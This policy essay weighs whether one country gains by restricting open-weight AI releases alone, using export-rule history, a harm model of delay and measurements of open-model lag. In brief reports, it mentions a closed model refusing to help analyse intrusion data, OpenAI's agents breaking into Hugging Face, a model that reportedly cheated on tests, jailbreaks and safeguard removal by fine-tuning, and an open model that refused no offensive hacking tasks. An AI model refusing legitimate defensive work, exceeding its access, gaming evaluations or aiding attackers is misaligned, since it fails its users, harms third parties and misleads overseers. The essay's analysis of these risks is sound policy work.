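# Can One Country Gain by Restricting the Release of AI Model Weights When Others Do Not?

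## What is a unilateral restriction on model weights, and who are the holdouts?

A unilateral restriction on model weights is a rule by which one country limits what its own AI developers may publish or export, when developers elsewhere face no matching rule. Weights are the numbers an AI model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers put their weights online for free. Researchers and officials have argued for several years over whether the weights of the most capable models should be withheld, since a model that helps a programmer find a flaw in software can also help a criminal exploit it. Much of the argument is about what a single government can achieve, because its laws mostly bind its own developers, and a model published abroad is available to everybody.

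### Weights, and why publication is final

Developers first write a model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. The output is close to meaningless until they train the model. During training, they feed in very large amounts of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, to improve the output. The result is a file of weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, notes that architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, whereas the weights of an advanced model take thousands of specialised chips and several months or more to produce. The weights are therefore the most expensive part of the system, but anyone who has the file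 can copy it.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this term from "open source", which in its older sense also covers the code and the training data. Many releases called "open" leave those out. Someone with only the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch but can run it and train it further, which is the access that matters for misuse. A closed model is one whose weights are private and which people can use only through its developer's own service.

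The developer of a closed model sees incoming requests and can ban an account, add a filter, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. These controls don't make a closed model safe by themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can patch those models for every user, but the Chinese company Z.ai cannot do this for its open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Z.ai can add protections to the version it hosts, but they don't apply when someone runs the weights on their own hardware.

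Safeguards trained into the weights themselves are not much more reliable. Özcan and colleagues describe how a user can change a model's behaviour at low cost by fine-tuning it, that is, training it a little more on new data. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident. Licence terms add little protection. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Copies of the weights also spread, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said of stolen weights that it would be hard to stop them from spreading further after a single diversion.

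A government that withholds weights for too long can still allow their publication later, though it will have lost any benefits of releasing them sooner, whereas if it allows publication too early, it cannot get the weights back. This is a reason for caution, but only until someone else publishes something equivalent.

### Three kinds of rule that are easy to confuse

Talk of "restricting open models" tends to run together rules that bind different people.

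- **Limits on publication** bind a country's own developers. A company that has trained a model may not post the weights, or may post them only after a test, a licence or a waiting period. Unilateral restriction, as the term is used here, means a rule of this kind.
- **Limits on access to closed models** bind the developer's dealings with particular customers or recipients. They settle who may use a private model, or who may hold a copy of its weights, and they leave publication alone.
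- **Limits on the use of foreign open models** bind people and firms at home. They may not run a model from abroad, or not for certain purposes.

On 27 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored near the top of industry benchmarks. US officials then floated limits on Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an opinion article against such limits, lists the proposals: a ban on Chinese models in government systems, an emergency declaration restricting commercial transactions that involve them, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. A group of 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them.

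Whatever their merits, those proposals would do little to stop misuse by people who ignore the law. A ransomware gang could still run Kimi K3 even if American banks were forbidden to. A limit on publication might have some effect on attackers because it governs whether the weights are released at all. For the same reason, its effect depends heavily on whether other countries also restrict publication.

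### The American rule of January 2025

The nearest thing to a legal precedent is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Bureau issued in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also added the weights of advanced AI models to the US list of export-controlled items, under a new entry numbered 4E091.

The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. The Bureau used this count as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. A developer needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, with an exception for 18 destinations, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, if the recipient was also headquartered in one of the listed places. For exports elsewhere, the Bureau would presume that a licence should be refused. The rule also covered weights trained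 abroad on advanced chips made with US technology.

All of this applied only to closed models, because the Bureau excluded any model whose weights were published. It also excluded published models that somebody had trained further, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a reference amount tied to the best published model, whichever was higher. An American developer therefore needed a licence, which the Bureau expected to refuse, to send its weights privately to a Brazilian company, but it could post the same weights on the internet for anyone to download, including that company.

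The Bureau explained that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that it judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that publication did more good than harm "for now", because small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattack, small firms could build products such as translation software, and governments could examine the models for themselves. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had taken a similar position in a 2024 report, proposing that the government collect evidence on open-weight models and compare it with set thresholds to see when the risks justified a change of approach.

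The Bureau also did not control closed models that were less capable than the best published one, since nobody would have reason to steal a model when they could download a better one. The threshold for control therefore rose with the best published model, even if a developer in another country released it. If a Chinese company had published a stronger model, the control would no longer have covered any closed American model below that level.

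The rule remained in law for about 18 months after the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. The announcement came on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which also said that officials had been told not to enforce the rule. Many accounts date the end of the rule to that day, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May 2026 decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed a new rulemaking. On 7 August 2026 the online federal code still referred to 4E091, the control on model weights, in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. The rule formally ended when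 a new rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a client note from another law firm, the new rule removed 4E091 along with the rest of the framework.

4E091 remained in the code for 22 months, but for all except the first four, the government had said openly that it would not enforce it. It also never covered publication. It therefore provides no evidence about whether a restriction on open weights works or fails, but it does provide an official statement of the considerations on both sides.

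### Does any country restrict publication now?

The United States did not restrict the release of model weights in the summer of 2026, and the news since then points to fewer controls on them. On 3 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework for testing advanced models before release. The resulting reviews are voluntary and exclude open-weight models. Officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) in the Daily Signal. The government did not plan to publish the framework, so the exemption is known from reporting such as Mitchell's and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Even an extended framework would not be a restriction as long as developers could decline the review and publish anyway.

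The best overview of other places is a July 2025 survey by Özcan and colleagues, which covers the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom. None of the regimes it describes forbids a developer to publish the weights of a capable model. The EU's AI Act covers open-weight models, and an accompanying voluntary code advises developers to take safety measures before release. Britain had no framework aimed at open weights. China requires developers to submit a model to its internet regulator before offering it to the public there, but according to Just Security, the regulator assesses the content of the model's output. The survey is more than a year old and covers only four jurisdictions, so it could miss a newer rule or one in a smaller country. It suggests that the unilateral restriction is still mainly a proposal, and that anyone estimating its effects has to reason from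 the behaviour of developers who are free to publish.

### The holdouts

A holdout is a country, or a developer in it, that goes on releasing weights which the restricting country would hold back. Who counts depends on who restricts. For a US restriction the main holdouts would be Chinese:

- DeepSeek, whose open-weight R1 drew worldwide attention in early 2025;
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group behind the Qwen family of models;
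- Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3;
- Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2.

Companies outside China can be holdouts too. The French company Mistral also publishes weights, and an American rule would bind it no more than it would bind DeepSeek. If France restricted releases and the United States did not, the holdouts would include Nvidia, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. A holdout need not be hostile or acting in bad faith. It may have weighed the same risks and reached a different conclusion, or it may sell a service that gains from wide use of its models.

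The effect of a unilateral restriction depends on how capable the best holdout is, since one holdout is enough to undermine it. Özcan and colleagues observe that when one company thinks a model is too dangerous to publish, another can release a similar one with hardly any evaluation. The same is true between countries.

### The objection from foreign release

Suppose an attacker cannot get what he wants from closed models, because their developers would refuse or ban him. He will use the best open-weight model he can find, wherever it was made. Let $D$ be the capability of the best open-weight model from the restricting country, and $F$ that of the best from anywhere else. The attacker has access to capability $\max(D, F)$. A restriction can lower $D$ but not $F$, so he loses nothing if the foreign models are already level or ahead, and otherwise has to wait until they catch up.

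The lag is the time between the first closed model at some level of capability and the first open-weight model at that level. The delay is the part of the lag caused by the restriction. Suppose a closed model reaches some level in January. Without the restriction, a domestic developer would have released an open-weight equal in June. With it, the first equal comes from a foreign developer in August. The lag is then seven months, and the delay is two.

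Export-control officials have long considered foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer can get an item from abroad in comparable quality and sufficient quantity. This test makes controls on model weights hard to justify, because a single published copy can supply the world. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security left models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations uncontrolled, partly because foreign sources already offered such models. It expected increasingly powerful foreign models to keep making controls on models behind the frontier "ineffective".

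Restriction also harms the country that imposes it, which strengthens the objection. Its developers lose users and influence to foreign developers who release open models. Restriction may also make it harder for the country to defend against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the intrusion data with a closed American model, which refused, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Just Security. The foreign models that people use instead may also have weaker safeguards than the ones withheld. The Next Web reports second-hand that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. On this view, a restricting country accepts these harms even though the same dangerous capabilities are still available from other suppliers.

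Supporters of a restriction reply that the foreign model may come months later than the domestic one would have, and that this delay helps if defenders use it to prepare.

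## Why would delay be worth anything if the same capability arrives anyway?

A delay reduces harm while it lasts, because attackers who depend on open weights have to do without the capability. If defenders use that time to prepare, it also reduces the harm attackers can do afterwards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for planning around this interval in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She disagrees with people who want to stop dangerous models from spreading at all, and with people who think there is nothing left to discuss because that goal is futile.

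### Why a given capability gets cheaper

Toner accepts most of the usual argument for keeping dangerous models out of circulation. AI models are improving at programming and scientific research, and at some point they could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Some people will try, society can't reliably stop them at present, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. She disagrees with the argument's last step, that only strict limits on access can manage the risk.

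Her reason is that training the best model gets more expensive over time, while matching a given level of performance gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. She therefore separates two possible policy targets. A *frontier target* is whatever system is the most advanced at the time, and a government can keep track of it by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. A *fixed-capability target* is a set level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. Misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough. The number of developers who can supply such a model keeps growing.

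Toner imagines that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become less effective even as they intruded on more people.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a model's performance as $p = f_a(f_h(i))$, where $i$ is the money a developer spends on computing, $f_h$ converts the money into computing operations, and $f_a$ converts the operations into performance. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, both functions rise. The same performance then costs less (the access effect), and the same money buys more performance (the performance effect).

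Training a model to a given level of performance has become much cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost about every six and a half months, or cut it roughly 160-fold in four years. Actual costs fell at a similar rate for one such task. Training a model to classify pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Running a capable model has become cheaper too. Toner wrote that a task that once needed a world-class cluster could often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, now puts the lag before such capabilities reach consumer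 hardware at a year or less.

Most attackers will never train a large model themselves. Falling training costs matter to them because more developers could then publish one. A government might persuade a handful of foreign companies to withhold their weights, but it is much less likely to persuade several dozen.

However, the performance effect helps defenders somewhat. The developers who spend the most also benefit from cheaper computing, so they tend to stay ahead and discover new capabilities first. That leaves a period in which a few companies know what a model can do and most attackers can't yet use it. Pilz and colleagues call this the critical period and point out that publishing the weights ends it at once. Toner calls it the adaptation buffer, and a plainer name is the preparation window.

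### Two ways to lengthen the preparation window

A restriction could help by making a capability available later. Toner supports "limited, targeted" efforts to do this, and she values the current pattern in which developers keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She doesn't propose a law against publishing weights, though, or discuss one country acting alone. The case for a unilateral restriction combines her argument with the claim that one country's law can delay the capability long enough to matter.

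The other way is to start preparing sooner. Toner says the window opens when defenders can clearly forecast a capability, which may happen before any model has it. She gives the example of uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. By 2025 she thought the window had opened for models that help novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help.

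*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier sources of warning. Developers could report how much computing power they use and register large training runs in advance, and outside testers could examine a model before its release. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, have already funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to become widespread.

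A country can benefit from early warning even if foreign developers show no restraint, but only if somebody acts on the warning. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### Lasting control, or none

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the main opposing view to Toner's, proposes treating AI somewhat as governments treat nuclear and biological weapons. States would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect weights from theft, and closed models would carry safeguards against misuse. The paper also calls for an international agreement not to publish the weights of models above certain capability levels, such as the skill of an expert virologist.

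Some people think attackers have a lasting advantage in the areas that matter most. An engineered virus can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment for it. Power and water systems may run software with known flaws for years or decades, because the operators can't interrupt service or the supplier has gone out of business. Attackers would keep their advantage even if defenders had the same model, because a defender has to find every flaw and an attacker needs only one that was neglected.

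Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say that it gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, so Toner is a little unfair to read their proposal as a plan to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. She observes that many people who advocate nonproliferation turn out, when she questions them, to want a delay of a year or two. They still disagree, because Toner expects long-term control of access to become both invasive and ineffective, while Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defences can catch up in some fields. If those doubts are right, a delay of a few months postpones some attacks but leaves the later danger almost as large. They also propose an international ban, so their proposal lends only limited support to a country acting alone.

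People who favour open weights often cite the same fall in costs as a reason not to restrict them at all. Dario Amodei also called banning open models protectionist and ineffective, according to Fortune (2026), although his company, Anthropic, develops closed models and declined to sign the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that the letter had 235 corporate signatories by early August.

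Toner answers that the danger remains even if a ban is futile. If models that can help cause a catastrophe are going to spread, somebody has to reduce what people can do with them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues more bluntly in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model under any circumstances and deal with catastrophic risks. That goes too far, since a law could leave publication alone and still require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would lower the risk from every model at once. It is unclear whether such measures would lower it enough.

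The argument from futility also conflates preventing a capability's spread with delaying it. Falling costs are good evidence that one country can't keep a capability out of circulation forever, but they don't show that it can't delay the capability's arrival, and Toner's argument requires only a delay.

### What a delay saves

A simple calculation separates the benefit of waiting from the benefit of preparing. Let $h$ be the monthly harm attackers would cause with public weights if defenders did nothing. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. Suppose adaptation progresses evenly over $L$ months and eventually removes a share $r$ of the harm. The restriction delays the release of the weights by $D$ months, where $D < L$.

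Without a restriction, the weights appear at month 0 and defenders start adapting the same day. After $t$ months, the monthly harm is $h(1 - rt/L)$. It falls until month $L$ and then stays at $(1-r)h$, the part that adaptation can't remove.

Now suppose that the weights appear at month $D$ but the defenders still start at month 0. From month $D$ onwards, harm is the same as it would have been without the restriction. The saving is the harm that would have occurred before then:

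$$\int_0^D h\left(1 - \frac{rt}{L}\right)dt = hD - \frac{rhD^2}{2L}$$

If nobody prepares until the weights appear, the whole sequence simply starts $D$ months late. The early months, when harm is highest, still happen. Counting up to a fixed date well after adaptation has finished, the only thing the delay removes is $D$ months at the final, lower rate, so the saving is

$$(1-r)hD$$

If adaptation could remove all of the harm ($r = 1$), an idle delay would save nothing. The value of the head start is the gap between the two results, $rhD(1 - D/2L)$.

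Suppose, using invented numbers, that public weights cause 100 units of harm a month, that adaptation steadily removes 80% of that harm over 24 months, and that the restriction delays the weights by five months. If defenders use those five months to adapt, the delay prevents about 458 units of harm, roughly a third of the 1,440 that would otherwise occur in the first two years. If they don't, it prevents 100 units.

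| Case | Harm saved | Monthly harm when the weights appear |
|---|---|---|
| No delay; defenders start on the day of release | 0 | 100 |
| Five-month delay; nobody prepares | 100 | 100 |
| Five-month delay; defenders work at half speed | 290 | 92 |
| Five-month delay; defenders work at full speed | 458 | 83 |
| No delay; defenders get five months' extra warning and use it | 358 | 83 |

A short delay does not make society ready for the release. Even with full preparation, harm starts at about 83 a month when the weights appear, because defenders have done only five months of a 24-month job. The benefit of the head start comes gradually, since adaptation finishes 24 months after the delay begins instead of 29.

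The last row compares Toner's two ways of lengthening the window. Five months of extra warning saves about 358 units if defenders use it, and a delay of the same length saves 100 more because attackers also have to wait. Warning therefore provides most of the benefit in this example without restricting anyone's releases. But it saves nothing if the government ignores it, while a delay saves 100 units even if defenders don't use the time.

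The calculation probably overstates the benefit of the restriction, because it assumes that defenders would otherwise start work on the day the weights are released. Usually a closed model with the same capability has already appeared by then, which gives them some notice. If they had already been working for three months, the five-month delay would save about 408 units instead of 458.

### Where the assumptions may fail

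Adaptation is unlikely to progress evenly. If a single patch removed the whole 80% after one month, harm would be down to 20 a month when the weights arrived, but the delay would save only 180 units, because defenders would have removed most of the harm quickly even without it. If defenders instead spent the first six months on planning and purchasing, with no effect on attackers, harm would still start at 100 a month, but the delay would save the full 500. Low harm on arrival is therefore a poor measure of how much a delay has saved.

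The share of harm that adaptation can remove matters more than the pace of adaptation, and Toner differs from Hendrycks and colleagues on this share. Suppose it is 20% instead of 80%. The five-month delay then prevents about 490 units of harm with preparation and 400 without, so preparing makes little difference. After the delay, attackers cause at least 80 units a month indefinitely. Someone who believes the share is this low will want to keep the weights private for much longer than five months, which one country can't arrange.

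The calculation also assumes that foreign weights are no more harmful than the domestic ones they replace. The difference may not matter much for a determined attacker, who can choose the foreign model on the same day with or without a restriction. It could matter for companies and hobbyists who would have used a domestic model with better safeguards and now use the foreign one. If their switch raised harm by 10% from month five, the extra harm would be about 98 units by month 24, a fifth of the saving, and would grow by 2 units a month after that.

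Complacency could do more damage. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping advanced models away from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading cyber infrastructure. If defenders work at half speed because the restriction makes them feel safe, the saving falls from 458 to 290. If the diverted money never comes back, and adaptation ends up removing 70% of the harm instead of 80%, the extra harm would cancel the entire benefit of the delay in a little under five years. The warning is a prediction, and a government could avoid the problem by paying for defences while it restricts releases, but a restriction would not require it to do so.

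A restriction might also slow defenders directly, because they use open weights too, as Hugging Face did after the July 2026 intrusion. According to the industry letter, open weights also make safeguards easier to develop, though Amodei disputes that they necessarily do. As a partial remedy, Pilz and colleagues suggest giving the weights to selected researchers under controlled conditions, but a small hospital or water company is unlikely to be selected.

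Some defences may improve only once attacks begin. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish proactive adaptation, which anticipates a risk, from reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears. Bank staff, for instance, can train against imagined frauds but learn more from real ones. If half of the adaptation in the example had to wait for real attacks, the delay would save about 279 units. Defenders can learn some of this earlier by using a closed model to attack their own systems, or by watching how people misuse a model during a limited release, but neither will reveal every method that a much larger number of attackers would think of.

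The calculation assumes that attacks prevented during the delay don't happen later. Criminals who sell stolen data every month may well lose that income for good, but a group planning one large attack may carry it out when the weights appear. The benefit of delaying that group depends almost entirely on what defenders do in the meantime.

Toner also worries more generally that AI may advance too quickly for any of this to work. She imagines several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and perhaps a loss of control over AI systems all arriving within a few years, and says that in that case she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Defences could fall behind even a single threat if infrastructure operators found it very hard to change their security practices. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would cut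 short the time to prepare even if no one released a new model.

Recent measurements lend some support to Toner's worry. Since late 2025, Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models are three to seven months behind closed ones, depending on the date and the skill, and a restriction can account for only part of that gap. If a dangerous new capability appeared every six months and each took 24 months to adapt to, defenders would soon be working on four at once, probably with many of the same people and the same budget. A standing restriction would delay each new capability, so it would keep producing savings, but the part that depends on preparation would shrink as the work piled up. Toner still thinks effort is better spent making the most of short windows than trying to restrict access, and she says that doing it well would take several large, urgent projects for each threat.

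## How far behind have foreign open-weight models been?

In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so for now the figures also roughly measure how far foreign open-weight models trail American closed ones. Much of the spread in the results comes from evaluators using different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

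### How researchers measure a lag

Evaluators usually estimate the lag at a given level of capability by taking a new open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model with about the same score, and calculating the time between their release dates.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre, measured its hacking skill in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Another test consists of 285 hacking puzzles. CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A model that scores 400 points higher than another on the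 resulting scale has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model solves it half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91% of the time.

GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from 5 February 2026. The lag is 131 days, or a little over four months. The dates are not entirely settled, since Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* dates GLM-5.2 to 22 June, which would add six days.

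The choice of level can matter far more than that, because scores jump when new models come out. On Epoch AI's general index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. The first open-weight model to pass it was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, so the lag at GPT-5's level was about eight and a half months. But no closed model got clearly past 150 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, so at a level of 151 the same open-weight model lagged by only five months.

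### General capability

Epoch AI's earlier comparisons used individual tests. It reported that in late 2024, OpenAI's o1 beat the best downloadable model, Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on a set of hard maths problems. Comparisons like these go out of date quickly, because a test can no longer separate strong models once they all do well on it. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 had scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond in CAISI's tests and Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 had scored 90.9%, although Opus 4.8 was well ahead on harder tasks.

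The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to estimate that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out a month earlier.

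Epoch AI's next estimate, in May 2026, was a gap of four months and 8 points. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To test for significance, they resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. They treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

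That rule is lenient, because a model that is probably worse than its rival can still pass. It also favors models with few test results, since their scores are more uncertain and overlap more easily with those of better models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The 8-point gap also suggests that four months is too low an estimate. Epoch AI compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An attacker who wants an open-weight model as good as a particular closed one would probably have to wait closer to six months than four.

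The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four is not good evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind. Epoch AI had changed its method, four months is within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate, and the earlier average included the months when Llama had caught up.

CAISI's general estimates are longer. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. Two months later, GLM-5.2 reduced the lag to six months by matching GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

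*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and uses separate tests for each, on the grounds that a test can tell good models from bad ones only for a limited period. It measures how long open developers took to match the closed model that began each era. For reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, open developers took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, also open, passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

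The analysts conclude that catch-up time halves with each era. That is a strong claim to base on three eras, especially as they chose the models and tests partly by judgement. The six-month figure is more convincing because CAISI matched the same two models using mostly different tests.

### Hacking skill

The most detailed public measurement of the cyber lag is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

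At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and gave the models twenty times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

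The second kind of test simulated an attack on a whole network. In one simulation, a model had to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

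AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, which fits GLM-5.2 but slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 is the more relevant model because an attacker can choose the best one available. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so by its own measure the gap had narrowed.

Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In October, Epoch AI ranked it first among open-weight models on a new index of cyber skills and placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. If Epoch AI counted back from the August release, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6. Yet CAISI and AISI had already found the older GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, at least on shorter tasks. Either Epoch AI's tests are harder for open-weight models than CAISI's and AISI's, or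 GLM-5.3 improved less than its reputation suggests.

Other tests of GLM-5.3 point to a smaller gap. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model produced nearly as many working browser exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, which is four months older. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026). Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, eight months earlier, which suggests a lag of eight months or less.

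| Date of estimate | Measure | Domain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AISI, internal tests of models from January to September | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, general index since January 2023 | General | 3.5 months (1.1–5.3) |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, general index since January 2026 | General | 4 months; 6 under the stricter rule |
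| Mid-2026 | AISI, GLM-5.2 on 70 narrow tasks | Cyber | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | AISI, GLM-5.2 on simulated attacks | Cyber | Just under 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Agent tasks | 4.8 and 6 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
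| October 2026 | Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 on the cyber index | Cyber | 6–7 months |

### Where the nine-month figure comes from

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* said in its headline that Chinese models may fall behind "by up to nine months". The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. It argues that the gap could grow to nine months if Chinese developers have less access to chips and can no longer train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation.

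Tom's Hardware gives no source for its nine-month figure, though it cites Reuters on a delay to Z.ai's releases, Bloomberg on spare computing capacity in Asia and The Information on DeepSeek's difficulties with distillation. The figure may draw on Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, which also gives a lag of three to six months and quotes an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation. Doubling the middle of that range gives nine months. Another possible source is an older remark by David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", which 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes. The Tom's Hardware article doesn't connect its figure to either one.

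The nine months is therefore a projection of what might happen under certain conditions, and isn't comparable to the measured lags. The article also misdescribes one of the measurements it uses. It presents Epoch AI's six to seven months as the gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Epoch AI compared GLM-5.3 with the earlier closed frontier, and only on cyber skills.

Tom's Hardware did report some evidence that the gap was widening that autumn. On an index published by the company Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese scores slightly. Converting the 18-point gap into months would also require knowing when a closed model first scored 47 on the new version of the index.

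### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement is about which tests to trust. Developers can prepare a model for a public test by training it on similar exercises, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests. Epoch AI's index relies heavily on public tests, so it expects its estimate of the lag to be too short.

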